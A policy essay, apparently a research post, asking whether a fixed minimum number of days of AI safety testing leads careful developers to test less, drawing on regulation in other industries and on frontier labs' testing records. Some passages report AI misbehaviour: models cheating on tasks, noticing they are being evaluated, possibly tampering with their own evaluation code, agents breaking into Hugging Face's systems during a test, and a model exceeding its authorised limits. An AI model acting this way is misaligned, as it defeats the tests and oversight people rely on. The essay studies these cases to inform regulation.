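Horowitz also points out that the size of the margin depends on how the regulator measures compliance. A daily limit would probably make plants discharge less than a monthly average does, because a single bad day would count as a violation. An annual average would have the opposite effect, since good months would cancel out bad ones. An AI regulator could encourage a larger margin by requiring a model's safeguards to pass every official test instead of averaging the results.

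Plants also keep a smaller margin when there is less monitoring. Chakraborti, in *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution*, used a 70 percent fall in the monitoring of rivers and other waters to study 264 municipal plants in three states. Where monitoring fell, plants increased their discharges by 18 to 39 percent relative to other plants. Larger penalties may not make up for weak monitoring. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of manufacturers between 1995 and 2001, found that making penalties more certain or more severe could be counterproductive where enforcement was weak, but that both deterred pollution where enforcement was strong.

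None of this research compares the same plants before and after they first received a limit, so it can't rule out that a few very clean plants relaxed when they saw how much pollution the law allowed. Horowitz asks, but does not answer, whether managers use the permitted level as a benchmark when they tell the public how well they are doing. But most plants discharge less than half of what they are allowed to, which they would not do if firms had a strong tendency to move towards the legal limit.

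### Cars built for the test

A mill tests the same wastewater that enters the river, but a car's laboratory test can differ from ordinary driving in many ways. In 2009 the European Union adopted targets for the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, and used a laboratory test to check whether they were met. The test was gentler than real driving, and its loose rules gave makers a good deal of freedom in how they prepared the car.

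Official emissions fell, but emissions on the road fell much less. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated in *From Laboratory to Road* that new cars in 2001 used about 9 percent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and that the gap had grown to about 42 percent by 2015. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) also found, using Dutch drivers' fuel purchases, that the gap grew sharply after the EU introduced its targets.

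Reynaert and Sallee argue that buyers of these cars probably gained overall. Official figures misled them about fuel costs, but carmakers saved money on engineering and passed much of the savings on through lower prices. Those lower prices did not compensate other people harmed by climate change. An AI company's customers could similarly benefit from cheap, superficial testing while other people faced most of the risk.

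Crash tests show how narrow the effect of a test can be. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the outer quarter of the front end, on the driver's side. The law did not require the test, but carmakers redesigned their vehicles to do well in the published ratings. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for protecting the driver. Only one would have earned a good rating for protecting the passenger.

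The redesigned cars protected drivers better, but in many cases the makers improved only the part of the car that the institute was testing. The institute began rating passenger-side protection in 2017, which gave makers a reason to strengthen both sides.

An AI developer could train its model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in an official test but not similar ones. Testers could check for this by including some attacks the developer has not seen, much as the institute did when it moved the barrier to the other side of the car.

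### Auditors whom the factory chooses

Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, which gave them a simpler way to satisfy their regulator than cutting pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

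Under the usual system, many audit reports gave readings just below the legal limit. The researchers had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the independent teams put the share at 59 percent.

The researchers then changed the system for about half of the 473 plants in the experiment. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

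The bunching in Gujarat was therefore mostly in the reports. Most of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but someone who saw only the reports might have concluded that the limit had led clean plants to pollute more and dirty plants to pollute less. If AI developers all begin to report just over twenty days of testing, outsiders will need to know what happened on those days before they can tell whether there is a ceiling effect.

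The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the checks or the pay. Another experiment by the same researchers over the same period suggests that checking more often is not enough. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the rate of official inspections at some Gujarat plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because inspectors using their own judgement had been better at finding the worst offenders.

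### How the industries compare

The table summarises how firms responded to each requirement.

| Requirement | What counts towards it | Firms that fell short | Firms already above it | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing hours | Staff time, which the home largely controls | Added staff, often aides | Cut back in several states | Fewer skilled nurses and support staff |
| US water permits | Discharges, which vary by chance | Often cut pollution well below the limit after a fine | Stayed far below the limit, and went lower when the state fined others | Few signs of one, though plants polluted more when monitoring fell |
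| EU carbon dioxide targets | A laboratory result | Improved much more in the laboratory than on the road | No clear evidence | Cars prepared for the test |
| Small-overlap crash test | Damage on the driver's side | Strengthened the driver's side | No clear evidence | Weaker protection for passengers |
| Gujarat pollution limits | A reading by an auditor | Often appeared to comply until the audits changed | No clear evidence | False reports |

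The evidence best supports the prediction that firms leave a margin where chance and penalties matter. Mills that were uncertain of their results kept well away from the limit, and moved further away when penalties seemed more likely. The evidence also supports the prediction that a narrow test distorts effort, both for cars and, in a different way, for nursing homes that replaced nurses with aides.

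There is less evidence that firms do exactly the minimum when they control the quantity being regulated. Florida's nursing homes averaged only three minutes of aide time above the old minimum, but individual homes may have varied widely. In New Mexico and Vermont, the homes that had been below the minimum ended up about 0.1 hours above it. Nursing homes can't control their hours perfectly, because staff call in sick and the number of residents changes. An AI developer should need a smaller margin if the minimum is set in days of testing, which are easier to control.

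Nursing homes are also the only case here with direct evidence about firms that already exceeded a new minimum. If Developers D and E reacted as strongly as the best-staffed homes in New Mexico and Vermont, a 20-day minimum would lead them to cut a third of their testing beyond 20 days. D would test for about 33 days instead of 40, and E for about 47 instead of 60. The average across all five developers would be 28 days, one day more than with no rule. Regression to the mean may explain some of the fall in staffing at those homes, so D and E would probably cut less than this, and the average gain, at least measured in days, would be somewhat larger.

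## How much do AI developers test, and do their choices follow the rules?

The public has no record of AI safety testing comparable to the data regulators have on nurses' hours or a paper mill's discharges. Developers describe at length which tests they ran, but they rarely seem to publish how many days or staff hours the tests took. The best public figures cover the time outside testers had with a model before its release, which is only part of the total testing time.

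### Time for outside testers

The blogger miclchen collected many of these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using evaluators' reports and system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some errors may remain. The table adds details from METR and Anthropic, and NPR's figure for Astra. Among the testers, Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive people, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body. The weekday counts are approximate and ignore public holidays.

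| Model | Released | Outside tester | Stated time | Weekdays | Kind of access, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Unclear | Prompts and answers only |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) | 50 | Versions from several stages of training |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | – |
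| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | An earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 of work | 20 and 15 | Included the model's reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | A week or less | 5 or fewer | An early version (AISI) |
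| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 9 | Two versions, with their reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | A week | 5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | An early version |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | A week | 5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | Two versions |
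| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | – | Final version, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | 4 | – |

Seven of the models released since the EU published its Code in July 2025 have a stated figure for how long testers had access. Only GPT-5 reached 20 business days, and only if the count includes the week after METR shared its preliminary results. No tester had more than nine weekdays with any of the other six. GPT-5's four weeks of access began the same month the Code was published, so OpenAI may well have planned them before reading the final text.

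GPT-5 also came closest to the thirty days in the American executive order. CAISI had about a week with each of the two Claude models, both released before the order. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026).

There are far too few figures here to detect bunching. They come from three developers, many are rounded to whole weeks, and miclchen warns that many developers used outside testers without disclosing how long the testers had. The most common figure is about a week, which does not appear in any of the rules described earlier.

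The EU's twenty days would therefore be longer than almost all outside testing, so there is little testing above the minimum for a ceiling effect to reduce. Developers' own teams may test for much longer, though, and we can't tell from the figures above whether they would cut back.

### The cut that came before the Code

OpenAI gave outsiders months to test its models in 2023 and 2024, but often only days by 2026. Most of that drop happened before the Code existed, so the EU's number is unlikely to be the main cause.

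In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" for evaluations, while testers had up to six months with GPT-4. A person testing o3, then about to be released, said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the change reckless. Sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition.

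OpenAI replied that automating some of its tests had let it shorten the testing period, and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks. This reply is reasonable, like Microsoft's similar argument about counting hours, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint that people had too little time and too few resources to find and fix problems.

The accusations came from anonymous sources, and METR's records support them only in part. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 but three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, longer than the report suggests.

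According to Windows Central, a source said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test that lasted only the minimum twenty business days would have ended about a month too early. Testers in 2022 had to invent many of their methods, and a team with today's tools might find the same problems sooner, but the example shows why the last forty days of a sixty-day test can be worthwhile.

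OpenAI had no official number to anchor on when it made these cuts. Competition seems to have been enough to cause them, as in the model of two developers who each test for 20 days although both would prefer 60.

### What testers can do in a week

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. They can run existing benchmarks and try familiar attacks, but usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat one that failed.

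Apollo ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, before the model's release on 5 February. In early tests, the model's output often mentioned that it was being evaluated, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop and declined to give a formal assessment. A rule that counted only days of access could still have credited Anthropic with up to eight weekdays of external testing.

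METR also got less than two weeks of useful testing from its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It first got access on 4 November 2025. OpenAI supplied another version on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that this was the final one. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Apart from a few findings about an early version, METR reported only results from after this warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

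Some problems would remain even if testers had more time. METR (2026) had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including information about incidents inside OpenAI. It tried to estimate how long a programming task could be, in hours of skilled human work, for the model to have a 50% chance of completing it. But the model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. It also wrote that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

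Under Charnock and colleagues' classification, all of METR's access to the model itself was "black-box". Testers with this access can read what a model writes, including its reasoning, but can't examine the calculations inside it. At the other extreme, "white-box" access lets them inspect and change those calculations, which can reveal abilities that prompts alone would miss, but it also makes the developer's secrets easier to steal. A developer could therefore meet a twenty-day minimum while withholding the access that would help testers most.

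Longer access also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer's staff have to oversee the testers, the release may be delayed, and the model may change so much during twenty business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

### How hard developers try

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation with the "state of the art" standard in the EU Code. Three of them described their methods:

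- Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to five tries at some virology tasks, improved its prompts after studying failures, and tested a version trained without refusals.
- OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 12 tries at hacking challenges and also used specially trained versions.
- Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 tries at hacking tests and 50 at tests of deceptive behaviour.

For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

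How many times a tester tries a task can matter more than how many days the testing lasts. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each try, a tester who tries once will probably miss the ability. Five independent tries would reveal it 41 percent of the time, 12 tries 72 percent, and 50 tries more than 99 percent. A computer can run all 50 at once, so two developers who each report 20 days of testing on the same model could have made very different numbers of tries and reached opposite conclusions.

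The comparison covers only what developers published, and some may have tested well without reporting it. Some of the models, including Meta's Llama 4, came out before the Code did, so the comparison is better evidence of developers' habits than of their response to a rule. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and Meta did not, but neither had described its elicitation. If developers that didn't describe their elicitation put little effort into it, a minimum requirement could raise standards considerably among these five.

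A suitable minimum for computing power would depend on the test. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, the largest budget it had used, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. AISI used up to 100 million tokens in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder. A budget of 5 million tokens would have been nearly enough for METR's programming tasks, but AISI's earlier results suggest that long cyberattack tests with that budget would badly understate what models can do.

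AI companies are replacing some of their in-house human testing with automated testing. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during training and based its assessment of dangerous capabilities on the highest scores any of them achieved. It also ran about 2,400 automated investigations of the model's behaviour, in which another AI model asked the questions and scored the answers. This supports OpenAI's argument that developers can do a lot of testing in a short time.

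But Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to fix the software used to test it. A model with harmful goals could tamper with its own evaluation this way. Anthropic found no sign of this and thought the risk was low, but it expects the problem to grow if staff accept code changes they don't fully understand. Extra days would at least give staff time to check the model's changes.

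### When developers did more than any rule required

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, after AISI had tested it for three working days. Nineteen days later, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally but held it back from the public for months. The company treated the two models differently even though the same laws applied to both.

Anthropic's findings about Mythos probably explain most of the difference. According to Raconteur, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and it let only selected organisations use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. A public release could have helped criminals attack many computer systems, and Anthropic would have taken much of the blame.

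The American executive order can't have caused the decision, because President Trump signed it in June, about two months after Anthropic announced the restricted release. Mythos seems to have influenced the government instead, since Jordamøn describes the White House considering compulsory evaluations in response to it. Government pressure did become important later. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the US placed export controls on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

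OpenAI's decisions followed incidents and worrying test results. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced another pause, with no end date. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

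Some of the extra effort would not count as testing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it began monitoring for signs of misbehaviour in all outside use of the model that involved tools, which it said came "with significant compute cost". A law that counted days before release would not credit the company for this monitoring.

In the textbook model, a frightening discovery raises the losses a developer expects from a release, so *t\** can jump from a few days to several months. A twenty-day minimum would have had no direct effect on Mythos, and the one in the EU Code did not lead Anthropic to release the model on day 21. This is some evidence against a strong ceiling effect, at least where the danger is obvious. It is weaker evidence about ordinary releases, because a company that quietly drops its last two weeks of testing doesn't make the news. And these companies delayed or paused their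 work, which is different from testing for longer.

A minimum testing requirement matters more for a model like Opus 4.6, in which no one has found anything alarming. Developers extend their precautions after they discover a danger, but they have to test well enough to discover it first.

Incidents can also reduce outside testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after a failure of security controls and model behaviour during testing. Anthropic then launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI early access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, although similar American organisations did get access. The reason is unclear, and The Next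 Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this may have been a one-off decision, not a new policy.

Anthropic, which had held back Mythos for months, also cut the time it gave AISI, an outside tester, to zero. It could do this because no British law required it to give AISI any time. A compulsory minimum for independent testing could have prevented the cut.

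### Minimums that developers set themselves

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The promise set a minimum for safety research, and only indirectly for testing, but it is a rare example of a developer committing to a number.

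The company never gave the team anything close to that share and repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power, according to *Fortune*'s sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Nobody outside the company could check how much computing power the team had received, and no regulator could penalise the company for the shortfall.

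The wording of the pledge would also have weakened it over time. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 percent of the new total. A legal minimum set as a fixed amount also becomes a smaller share of a developer's resources as those resources grow.

Anthropic loosened one of its own minimums more openly. Its original safety framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold, or every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. This explanation is convenient for the company, but it is plausible and matches the worry that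 a rule about one quantity draws effort away from others.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the EU Code, also uses a six-month interval. Its imaginary company repeats the full assessment of its most capable public models at least that often, with some exceptions, and runs lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles. METR stresses that the template is not its view of an ideal framework, but a new developer might still copy the interval without asking whether its own models need more frequent tests.

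### Preparing for China's tests

Little public evidence shows how Chinese developers prepare for the test they have to pass, although its published numerical requirements should make them the best case to study. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company that had failed its first official review and received no clear explanation. The company asked its peers for advice, guessed at what to adjust and passed on its second attempt, in a process that took months. Other preparations included removing problematic material from training data and building lists of sensitive keywords.

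This looks more like the compliance margin than a ceiling effect. One person could run the published standard's checks in a few days, but officials also ask the model their own questions, and companies can't be sure which answers will satisfy the officials. But the extra months went mainly to political content, so they wouldn't have revealed whether the model could help with a cyberattack. We also can't tell from one employee's account how companies behave once they know how to pass.

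### The data that would show a ceiling effect

To find a ceiling effect, researchers would need to know when testing of each model began and ended, how many staff hours and how much computing power it took, and which version the testers had. They would need these records for models released before and after the rule, and preferably for similar models the rule did not cover.

Because automation makes hours a poor guide, it would also help to know when testers found each serious problem. Cutting testing to 20 days is probably dangerous if testers are still finding a serious problem every few days at that point, but it may not be if they have found none since day 8.

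Even with complete records, researchers might need a while to detect a rule's effect. Suppose careful developers' testing times vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 15 days, and a rule reduces them by an average of 10 days, about what the nursing-home results implied for D and E. Researchers would need roughly 35 releases before the rule and 35 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. Five careful developers that each released six models a year would take a little over a year to produce the second group.

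Developers hold nearly all of this information. Evaluators know how long they had with each model, but they can't always publish what they learn. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it relies on developers for early access.

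California's SB 53 should produce more evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. But a company could comply without stating how many days it spent on testing.

The European Commission is in a better position because it can use its new powers to ask each developer for the dates, staff hours and computing budgets of every major evaluation since 2024. Those records would cover the last models tested before the twenty-day figure existed.

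## Can a minimum be written so that developers have reason to exceed it?

Lawmakers will probably have to write their testing rules before anyone has studied records like these. The table lists six designs that could replace or accompany a fixed number of days. The wording is illustrative.

| Design | How a rule might read | What it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of adequacy | "Testing must be adequate to the risk. Fewer than 20 days will rarely be enough." | Stopping at exactly 20 days |
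| Rising minimum | "Developers may use a new model only for safety testing until *N* days after they register it. *N* rises every year." | Low minimums, and racing between rivals |
| Results-based stopping rule | "Testing must continue until a full week brings no new serious failure." | Satisficing |
| Publication or grades | "Developers must publish the dates, staff hours and computing power of each evaluation." | Cuts that nobody outside notices |
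| Rewards | "The safer half of the models that pass will earn a tax credit." | A 21st day that is worth nothing to the company |
| Assigned evaluators | "The regulator will choose and pay the evaluator." | Cheap tests and flattering reports |

### An adequate amount, with a number as an example

The EU Code already gives cautious developers some reason to plan for more than twenty days, because it offers that figure only as an example of adequate time. The number can still anchor developers' plans, though.

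Different wording might weaken that anchor. miclchen quotes a 2025 standard called AEF-1, under which at least 20 business days "are often necessary" to assess substantially novel systems. The Code calls such a period "appropriate", which sounds more like approval. "Necessary" implies that a shorter period may be too short, but not that 20 days is enough. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers respond differently to the two words.

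Schuett and colleagues prefer to start with broad principles because they assume that safety practices are still young and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more specific rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong, and they expect the right level of detail to differ between requirements. A law could therefore fix the number of days outsiders get with a model, which is easy to count, and require only that elicitation be adequate.

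The main drawback is that enforcement is difficult. To punish a developer for testing for only twelve days, officials would have to show that twelve was too few for that particular model, and the developer would know far more about the model than they did. Schuett and colleagues want governments to urgently build up the expertise to make such judgments. Until they do, a careless developer can claim that almost any amount of testing is adequate.

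California's law, which lets developers write their own safety frameworks, may already show the problem. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic supplemented its own safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. If Calvin is right, the law led Anthropic to make a weak legal commitment. That did not necessarily reduce the company's effort, since it kept its other policy too, but the state could presumably enforce only the weaker one.

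### A minimum that rises

Lawmakers could apply a rising minimum to a company's internal use of its models. For example, they could require a developer to file a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using it for anything except safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and eventually rise to 90.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the model from the code, so the auditor can date a checkpoint without seeing it. *Safety cases we can check together* suggests that the developer put a copy of the model in escrow so that outsiders can later check which model it used. The developer would release the copy on a schedule agreed in advance, for example once public models pose at least as much risk. An auditor would still need the company's own records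 to catch employees using a checkpoint that nobody had filed.

A compulsory wait before release makes testing much cheaper, even if it doesn't require any. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $1 million, and each day of testing costs $50,000 in staff and computing power. If the developer holds a model back only to test it, a day of testing costs $1.05 million. During a compulsory wait, the model would be idle anyway, so a day of testing adds only $50,000. If the value of another day of testing halves every 14 days, a developer that would normally stop on day 20 now has reason to continue until about day 81, so it would test throughout a 60-day wait. This works only if the wait blocks every profitable use of the model and the testers have nothing more valuable to do.

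Tying the wait to the model's fingerprint could discourage developers from fixing small faults. Suppose testers find a fault on day 9 of a 10-day wait. If the developer retrains the model to fix it, the repaired model has a new fingerprint and the wait starts again. Lawmakers could exempt safety fixes, but developers would then be tempted to describe other improvements as safety fixes.

Even a short wait would affect how companies work now. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A 10-day wait would have taken up to a quarter of that time.

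Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a narrower wait. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei announced this on 30 November 2026 in a post that recommended 60 to 90 days. He argued that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said that Anthropic might extend its wait. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That fits the earlier example of two developers who would each gain from testing for longer, but only if the other had to do the same.

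The effect of a wait also depends on how quickly developers replace their models. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At the 2026 pace, with a 90-day wait, the newest model a company could use to build its next one would be nearly two releases old. A 14-day wait would take up less than a third of that gap.

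Lawmakers also have to decide what makes the number rise. If it follows a fixed timetable, developers can't influence it, but it may not match the danger. If it follows what developers already do, they have a reason to do less, as in the ratchet effect. If it rises with a model's measured abilities, they have a reason to elicit those abilities badly. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal regulation, which would review every year which developers the rules cover. The proposal faces the last of these problems because it would eventually base that decision on capability instead of computing power.

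### Testing until the failures stop

A stopping rule based on test results would let testing run longer for a troublesome model than for an easy one. Suppose a team finds 10 new failures in the first week of testing, then 5, 2 and 1 in the next three. A fixed two-week minimum would let the team stop after finding 15 and miss the 3 that would have turned up in weeks three and four.

The team could have predicted this. If the weekly count keeps halving, the total number of failures still to come equals the latest week's count. That means about 5 more failures after week two and about 1 after week four.

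Suppose another model's team finds 4 new failures every week. After two weeks it has found only 8, so this model looks safer than the one with 15, although its failures show no sign of running out. Both teams would comply with a two-week minimum. If the rule instead required testing until a week brought no more than one new failure, the first model's team would stop after week four and the second model's team would keep going.

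A team can also stop finding new failures by testing badly. If it repeats the same attacks in week three, it will probably find nothing new. One safeguard is to have two teams test separately and compare their lists. If one finds 12 failures and the other finds 10, including 8 of the first team's 12, the second team seems to catch about two-thirds of all failures. Its 10 failures then suggest a total of about 15, of which the two teams have found 14, so perhaps one remains. If their lists shared only 4 failures, the same calculation would give a total of 30, with 12 still undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of problem.

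Some problems won't appear in any planned test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, and later restored limited access. A model may therefore still have problems after a week in which the current tests find nothing new.

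Developers already use versions of this approach. Under a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers look for signs that a model has picked up aims they didn't intend. If they find any, they look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again, until the model appears well aligned. Repeating this is risky because a flawed model may eventually pass by luck. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before outsiders get it. The company says its stricter requirements slow down releases, but it decides for itself when the evidence is good enough.

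For a company, the biggest drawback of a results-based rule is not knowing when it can release its model. The rule also puts pressure on testers. If an odd result appears on the last day of a week with no other new failures, someone has to decide whether it is a new failure or a variation on an old one, and calling it new could delay the release by another week.

### Publishing hours or grades

If developers had to publish how long they tested and what resources they used, a gradual decline from sixty days to forty would at least be visible. The safety team could point to it when executives proposed the next cut.

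Potential employees might care whether a developer exceeds the minimum, even if customers don't. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Because testers are scarce, they could still put real pressure on an employer if they could compare companies' records.

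Publication could also lead careful developers to test less. If E learned that its rivals tested for an average of 15 days, its executives would have a new argument for cutting back. Publishing only hours also makes developers who automate their testing look negligent, so developers should also publish when they found each serious problem.

Grades give developers something to aim for above a pass, as published crash-test ratings did for carmakers. But grades also create several thresholds instead of one, and developers may settle just above any of them. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He thinks reports have been revealing when companies respected the spirit of the exercise.

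### Rewarding the safer half

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose rewarding developers for being safer than their rivals. The regulator rejects any model below a minimum level of safety, then pairs the others at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair earns a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The other developer gets no premium but can still release its model. This is an "all-pay" auction, because developers who lose can't recover what they spent on safety.

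Suppose it costs *p* to reach the minimum. Without a premium for exceeding it, every developer that takes part spends exactly *p*, since spending more earns it nothing. The model leaves out lawsuits and reputation, so its developers would spend nothing on safety without the rule. The result therefore doesn't show that a minimum leads careful developers to spend less.

Now suppose a developer values the premium at *v*, and *F*(*z*) is the share of developers who value it at *z* or less. Its best choice is to spend

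*p* + *v* · *F*(*v*) − ∫₀^*v* *F*(*z*) d*z*.

If developers' valuations are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, this comes to *p* + *v*²/20, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the premium at $4 million expects to beat 40 percent of its rivals, so its chance of winning is worth $1.6 million. It spends $800,000 more than the minimum. One that values the premium at $10 million spends an extra $5 million, and the average extra spending across developers is about $1.7 million.

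In simulations with invented valuations, Bornstein and colleagues found that the auction raised participation by up to 15 percent and compliance by more than 20 percent, compared with a minimum alone.

The extra spending can never exceed the value of the premium. The paper's example, a $10,000 tax credit, would make no difference to a large AI company. Faster approval could be worth far more, but it might mean less outside scrutiny of the winners.

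The theory also assumes that the regulator's test data resemble the developer's, and that a safer model always costs more to make. The regulator also has to reduce safety to a single score. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. If scores depend largely on luck, developers have less reason to spend money improving them. Because there are only a few leading developers, they might also reach an understanding not to outdo one another.

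An auction avoids the ratchet effect because each developer's target depends on what its rivals do rather than on its own past effort. But it rewards developers for scoring well rather than for searching thoroughly for problems. A developer that found and reported a dangerous ability could lose the premium, so someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring.

### Evaluators whom the developer doesn't choose

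AI developers generally decide which outsiders test their models and what those outsiders can see. A law could instead let the regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, much as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors. An evaluator who thought twenty days was too short could then say so without risking the next contract.

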